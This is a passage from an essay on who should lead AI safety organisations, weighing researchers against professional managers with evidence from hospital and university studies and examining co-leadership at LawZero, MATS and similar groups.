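Mashelkar fits Goodall's theory well. His previous laboratory held 88% of the network's foreign patents, so he was asking others to do what he had already done. But even he achieved little until he could appoint directors who agreed with him. An AI safety board should probably ask what a candidate wants the organisation to do before asking whether they have done research.

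Studies of management training in firms have found mixed results. Acemoglu, He and le Maire found, according to Muñoz and Otero, that chief executives with business degrees did not improve their firms' performance and paid workers less. But Giorcelli found large improvements after American factories trained their middle managers and supervisors during the Second World War. A course in how to run a production line may be more useful than a general business degree.

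Teaching better methods can help without any change of leader. *Does Management Matter?* describes an experiment in which researchers gave free management advice to randomly chosen Indian textile factories, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment that randomly assigned managers to teams. The manager mattered greatly, even after allowing for each person's skill at the tasks.

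### Practising the work and learning to manage

The findings partly conflict because people treat "expert" and "manager" as opposites, when a leader can have both practised the core work and trained in management.

Goodall's study of American hospitals compared doctors with professional managers and counted doctors who had studied management simply as doctors. The advantage of doctor-led hospitals could therefore have come from medical knowledge, from the management skills of the doctors chosen to lead, or from neither. Only the Chilean study compared doctors with and without management training, and the training seemed to matter a good deal.

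Hiring customs may also explain why doctors look better in the United States and management graduates look better in Chile. Very few American hospitals were run by doctors, so a doctor who got the job had probably beaten several professional managers. Most Chilean hospitals were run by doctors, and an economist or engineer had to overcome a strong preference for them. In each country the rarer kind of leader did well, perhaps because only unusually good ones were chosen.

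If so, we should be careful with success stories in AI safety. Researchers run most technical groups, so a generalist who leads one today may be exceptional, and their success would not show that other generalists would do as well.

The studies also use different standards of expertise. The Chilean study counted anyone with a medical degree as a doctor, however good they were at medicine, while the economics study compared economists by how influential they had been. Research depends more on choosing the right problem than medicine does, since patients mostly arrive with a problem to treat. It is therefore quite possible that a research department gains a lot from having an excellent researcher in charge, even if a hospital gains little from having a doctor in charge.

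### How far the results apply to AI safety

Chilean hospital chief executives managed staff, budgets, buildings and equipment, and coordinated with other health services. In an AI safety organisation, a chief operating officer does much of this kind of work. The hospital chief executives didn't have to work out what a hospital was for or whether a treatment worked, because the government and the medical profession had largely settled those questions. The Chilean results are therefore more useful for choosing a chief operating officer than for deciding who should set a research agenda.

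Economics departments and research teams are better comparisons in this respect, since their heads influence what kind of research gets done. But the head of an economics department can judge work by the journals that publish it. AI safety has no equivalent of those 11 journals, and a group could publish many popular papers without making AI any safer.

Habryka argues for leaders who understand the problem themselves because of this lack of clear feedback, but it also makes a bad expert harder to detect. A confident researcher can lead a team in the wrong direction for years because there is no equivalent of a hospital's death rate, which would eventually reveal a poor chief executive.

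The English results are less relevant because those hospitals are much larger than AI safety groups. Janke, Propper and Sadun wrote in VoxEU that giving more power to the heads of small public organisations, such as schools, had improved results. Chile's reform also covered schools. *Managers' Productivity and Recruitment in the Public Sector* reports that schools appointed more effective heads, and their students did better, after selection became more open and competitive. Leaders of AI safety groups probably matter more than English hospital directors do, but this applies equally to researchers and generalists.

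AI safety groups are also young, and many lack systems that established hospitals and universities already have. The Indian textile factories gained so much because they had not used some fairly basic methods. A nonprofit that has grown quickly may be in a similar position, and its leader could fix a lot by copying other organisations. This favours leaders with management skill, though a researcher can also take advice.

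A more serious problem with applying the results is that most technical AI safety groups are still led by a founder, whereas the studies of hospitals, universities and laboratories are about people who took over existing organisations. A professional manager would not have started Redwood, so it makes little sense to ask whether one would have run it better in its first year.

The evidence becomes more useful when a founder leaves, because the board can then do much of what the Chilean hospitals did: advertise the post, ask outsiders to assess the candidates and pay enough to attract good ones. Those hospitals were replacing a system in which officials chose leaders largely at their own discretion, so a board that already searches carefully would gain less.

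We are unlikely to get a similar study of AI safety organisations soon, because the English and Chilean methods need many leaders and a common measure of results. A more realistic study would look at research teams inside larger organisations, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the safety departments of AI companies. These teams change leaders more often, and outside researchers could rate their work without knowing who had been in charge.

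The evidence so far modestly favours a good researcher as the head of a research group. Studies of universities, departments and research teams all support this, but none rules out that good groups attract good researchers as leaders, and none shows that a generalist would fail. For a campaign or a training programme, Goodall's theory would instead favour a leader who has run one before.

Nothing in the evidence suggests that boards should accept poor management from an expert. Doctors in Chile adapted when hospitals began to look for managers as part of a reform. The country's first postgraduate courses in health management opened at about that time, and the share of chief executives who were doctors with management training rose by about 15 percentage points. AI safety researchers who want to lead might also train in management if boards asked for it.

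## Can a researcher and a manager share the leadership?

A researcher and a manager can lead an organisation together, and some AI safety groups have worked this way for years. The two leaders need to know who makes which decisions, and how to settle the ones they share. Most research on shared leadership is about arts organisations and businesses, and it provides more evidence about what goes wrong than about whether two leaders do better than one.

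### Who decides what

The simplest arrangement is a researcher as chief executive with a strong chief operating officer, as at the Center for AI Safety. Dan Hendrycks leads it, and Kidd told Into AI Safety that its chief operating officer is Oliver Zhang, who left the MATS organising team to help found it.

Chief operating officers can have a lot of power. In spring 2026 the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank on the legal problems AI raises, advertised for a director of operations or chief operating officer. Either would control budgets, financial forecasts and reports to the board, and would settle disputes between teams over resources. A chief operating officer would also coordinate the executive team and run the organisation day to day, leaving the institute's director free for "executive and strategy work".

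Splitting the leadership between a researcher and a manager doesn't fully separate research decisions from management ones. If the chief operating officer calculates that the money will run out in 14 months, that largely determines whether the director can start a new research team.

A chief of staff has less independent power. LawAI advertised for one at the same time, to help its director, Christoph Winter, set goals, hire people and manage staff across teams, and possibly to represent the think tank in meetings with funders. According to 80,000 Hours, some chiefs of staff sit in on most of their leader's meetings and run the leader's inbox, while others take over one part of the work. Both kinds try to make the decisions the leader would make. This saves a researcher who leads an organisation a lot of time, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to overrule them.

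In a third arrangement, a manager leads the organisation and a scientific director chooses the research. The manager still controls the money, so they can underfund a project without being able to judge it. MIRI's board partly avoided this problem by giving its three leaders separate research budgets.

Finally, two co-directors can have equal authority, so neither can overrule the other. LawZero has this arrangement on paper, and MATS had it until 2026.

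### LawZero

LawZero develops AI that is meant to be safe by design, including a system that could monitor other AI systems. According to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio was its only president and also its scientific director when it launched in June 2025. Later that month it appointed Sam Ramadori as a second president. *Ex-BrainBox AI boss to lead Bengio's non-profit lab* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that LawZero had more than 15 researchers at the time.

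Bengio and Ramadori are now co-presidents of LawZero, with Bengio as scientific director and Ramadori as executive director. LawZero said Bengio would provide scientific leadership and Ramadori "operational and strategic expertise" while it hired technical staff and raised more money. Bengio added that Ramadori shared his view of how people should develop and use AI.

Ramadori is clearly a generalist. LawZero's *Sam Ramadori* lists 15 years in private equity, a business degree, law degrees and time running BrainBox AI, which uses AI to cut buildings' emissions. It mentions no earlier work in AI safety. Many employers in the field would have hesitated to hire him, but hiring an outsider is less risky when the other president is Bengio.

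His job is also broader than operations, since LawZero has a vice-president for those. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he expected the staff to grow from about 40 to 100 within a year, and eventually to well over 300. He was also seeking money from the Canadian government.

Two months later LawZero secured C$300 million from Canada and Germany, as *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports. LawZero plans to spend the money on more researchers, computing power and a Berlin office. Ramadori presumably deserves some of the credit, but the governments were also backing Bengio, one of the most famous scientists in the field.

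The division of work suits Bengio, who is still a professor at the Université de Montréal and would struggle to run a fast-growing organisation as well. But when LawZero announced Ramadori's appointment, it did not explain what would happen if the two presidents disagreed.

Bengio and Ramadori are probably less equal than their shared title of co-president suggests. Bengio founded LawZero, and its research follows his ideas. When LawZero (2026) announced its board, it named Bengio as one of six directors but did not name Ramadori, so Bengio helps oversee his co-president. Another director, Valérie Pisano, runs Mila, LawZero's operating partner and a research institute that Bengio founded.

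Bengio's position makes a deadlock over science unlikely. It could also make it hard for Ramadori to stop a research plan that LawZero can't afford, unless board chair Maria Eitel and other directors sided with him.

### MATS

Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith ran MATS for more than three years as co-executive directors. Kidd told Into AI Safety that he had been in charge of choosing mentors for the second programme, and that Smith joined shortly afterwards, when the original organisers were leaving. It was Kidd's first time managing people professionally.

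Kidd and Smith had both studied physics and done research, so they were not a pure researcher and a pure manager. MATS's *Ryan Kidd* mentions independent research on AI alignment, while MATS's *Christian Smith* lists operations jobs at several organisations as well as research at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. Kidd said they also agreed that an organisation should have proper human resources and a policy for keeping participants safe, which some other field-building projects saw as a burden. He thinks this helped MATS survive when many projects from 2022 did not.

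Kidd and Smith still shared the title in early 2026. By late November, MATS listed Kidd as chief executive and president and Smith as chief operating officer. Its chief of staff had been one of its research managers and, before that, had led science and research teams at Uber.

MATS has given no reason for the change on its staff page. An organisation of its size may need one person with final responsibility. The new titles may also describe how the two men already divided the work, as Bourgon's promotion did at MIRI. Both men stayed, and MATS grew enormously while they shared the top job, so the change isn't good evidence that sharing it had failed.

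### Two leaders in the arts and business

Theatres, orchestras and opera companies have long had two leaders. An artistic director decides what to perform and an executive director manages the money, and often both report to the board. *Collaborative Leadership in the Arts as a Unique Form of Dual Leadership* cites Reid and Karambayya (2009) as part of a challenge to the assumption that organisations normally have a single leader.

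A research director can reasonably be compared to a theatre's artistic director, because both are responsible for work that a finance specialist may not be able to judge. But a theatre finds out within weeks whether people want to see a play. An AI safety group has no such quick test, so its two leaders can go on disagreeing for much longer.

Salvaggio's *Dual Leadership in Arts and Culture Institutions* lists more creativity, better decisions and greater adaptability as benefits of having two leaders, and conflict, diverging aims and added complexity as the risks.

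When the two leaders disagree, the staff just below them may suffer most. Inside the Arts' *Shared Leadership Provides Opportunity To Manage Up* (2017) describes staff who are torn between the artistic programme and the budget, and don't know which leader to follow. In an AI safety group, the scientific director might tell the head of recruitment to wait for an outstanding researcher, while the executive director wants ten posts filled before a grant expires.

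Ebbers and Wijnberg's *Can Two Heads Lead?* looks at film projects with one manager concerned with art and another with commerce. It covers both role conflict, when people face incompatible demands, and role ambiguity, when they aren't sure what their job is. A clear job description can fix the ambiguity, but it won't help the recruiter above, who already has a clear job but whose bosses want different things.

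Large companies have similar problems. In *When Two Leaders Are Better Than One*, Watkins (2025) uses examples such as Netflix and Oracle to argue that having two chief executives can improve decisions and ease succession if their duties are clearly defined. He also warns that nobody may know who decides, and that outsiders may be confused. In a small example of this confusion, a photo caption in Patriquin's article wrongly calls Ramadori LawZero's chief executive.

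Personal relationships may matter more than formal duties. *The Potential of the Executive Duo Leadership*, based on interviews, found that successful pairs needed similar values and a personal relationship before they began to lead together. It also helped if they were at a similar stage of life and in similar financial circumstances. Kidd and Smith seem to have had at least the shared values. But people in a happy partnership may credit their friendship for harmony that was partly due to rules that prevented arguments.

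Interviews can't show whether an organisation would have done worse with one leader. The Chilean hospital study can't either, because it compared individual chief executives. But it suggests that a researcher trained in management could lead alone, since doctors with management training did well as chief executives.

### Should the organisation double its staff?

How a researcher and a manager share the leadership matters a lot, as a hypothetical case shows. A research nonprofit has 40 staff, and a funder offers enough money to grow to 80 within a year. The researcher thinks there are only about ten good candidates and too few senior people to supervise them. The manager thinks the nonprofit can build the systems it needs in time, and that the funder won't repeat the offer.

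| Arrangement | Who decides | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher as chief executive, with a chief operating officer | The researcher | The researcher turns down money that the nonprofit could have used well, and the chief operating officer can only appeal to the board |
| Manager as executive director, with a scientific director | The manager decides on growth, and the scientific director chooses the researchers | The manager accepts the money, then the scientific director rejects most of the candidates |
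| Two equal co-directors | Both | They can't agree, and the offer expires |
| Researcher as sole leader, with a chief of staff | The researcher | Nobody with independent authority can object |

The second arrangement can still deadlock. The manager has the final say on growth, but this only postpones the disagreement until the hiring rounds, when it is more expensive because the nonprofit may already have rented a larger office and promised the funder results. The two leaders would do better to agree on a hiring standard first, and accept only as much money as they can spend without lowering it.

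Equal co-directors decide more slowly, but they should approve fewer bad expansions. Suppose each would approve 80% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Rule | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| One leader decides | 80% | 30% |
| Both must agree | 64% | 9% |
| Either can approve | 96% | 51% |

Requiring both leaders to agree cuts the approval of bad plans by more than two-thirds, but it also blocks a fifth of the good plans that one leader would have approved. That trade-off is sensible for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as doubling the staff or closing a research programme, but not for buying software. The protection is also weaker than it appears from the table, because two people who see the same figures and talk every day will make many of the same mistakes.

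A board can settle disagreements between the two leaders, but directors who meet four times a year usually know less about the organisation than either leader does. If the leaders need the board to do this every month, it is in effect doing the chief executive's job.

The board also needs to know whom to hold responsible. If the nonprofit doubles in size and its research gets worse, the manager can blame the research agenda and the researcher can blame rushed hiring, and both may be partly right. One solution is to make one leader ultimately responsible for everything and give the other a veto over a few specified matters. For example, a manager in charge might need the scientific director's consent to hire researchers, while a researcher in charge might need the chief operating officer's consent to exceed the budget.

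### Very small organisations

Two full-time leaders make up 40% of a staff of five, but only 5% of a staff of 40. Experienced managers are also expensive. LawAI offered between $150,000 and $280,000 for its senior operations post. Sharing the leadership costs less if both leaders also do some of the research or run the programmes themselves, as founders often do.

A group of five mostly needs someone to make sure it pays people correctly and files its taxes. 80,000 Hours reports that even organisations with a chief operating officer almost always leave this work to other staff or outside consultants. A consultant who comes in one day a week adds only about 4% to the working time of a team of five. An experienced part-time chief operating officer can do more, such as preparing board papers, writing basic policies and setting up regular planning meetings.

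Neither is a real substitute for a partner. Someone who is there one day a week may not notice that researchers are about to leave, and is in a weak position to tell the founder that a project is failing.

A larger organisation can also provide support. LawZero, for instance, works from a floor of Mila's headquarters. But a host can hinder the work, as Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy did with the Future of Humanity Institute.

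### Finding a co-founder

Researchers who want to share the leadership from the start need to find a partner. Catalyze Impact, an incubator for AI safety nonprofits that Kidd has advised for years, helps founders look for partners whose skills complement their own. There seem to be no public figures on how often the pairs stay together or how well their organisations do. If pairs need a relationship before they lead together, matching strangers is risky, and new pairs should probably try a small project first.

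Funders give managers a strong reason to look for a researcher as a co-founder. Kidd told Into AI Safety that nonprofit founders mainly need references, and that the field's top researchers are often also its top strategic advisers. A manager from another industry is unlikely to know many of them. But a manager who chooses a co-founder for their reputation may end up with a researcher who attends only one meeting a month.

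Such a pair would technically satisfy Nanda's rule that a founding team needs someone highly experienced in AI safety, but the manager would still make most of the research decisions alone. The rule suggests that the experienced co-founder should have enough time and authority to stop a bad project, though it doesn't require that person to be chief executive.

According to Kidd, big funders often start by giving a new group enough money for three to six months, so that it can produce first results. Co-founders can use the same period to test their partnership, provided they agree at the start who keeps the project if one of them leaves.
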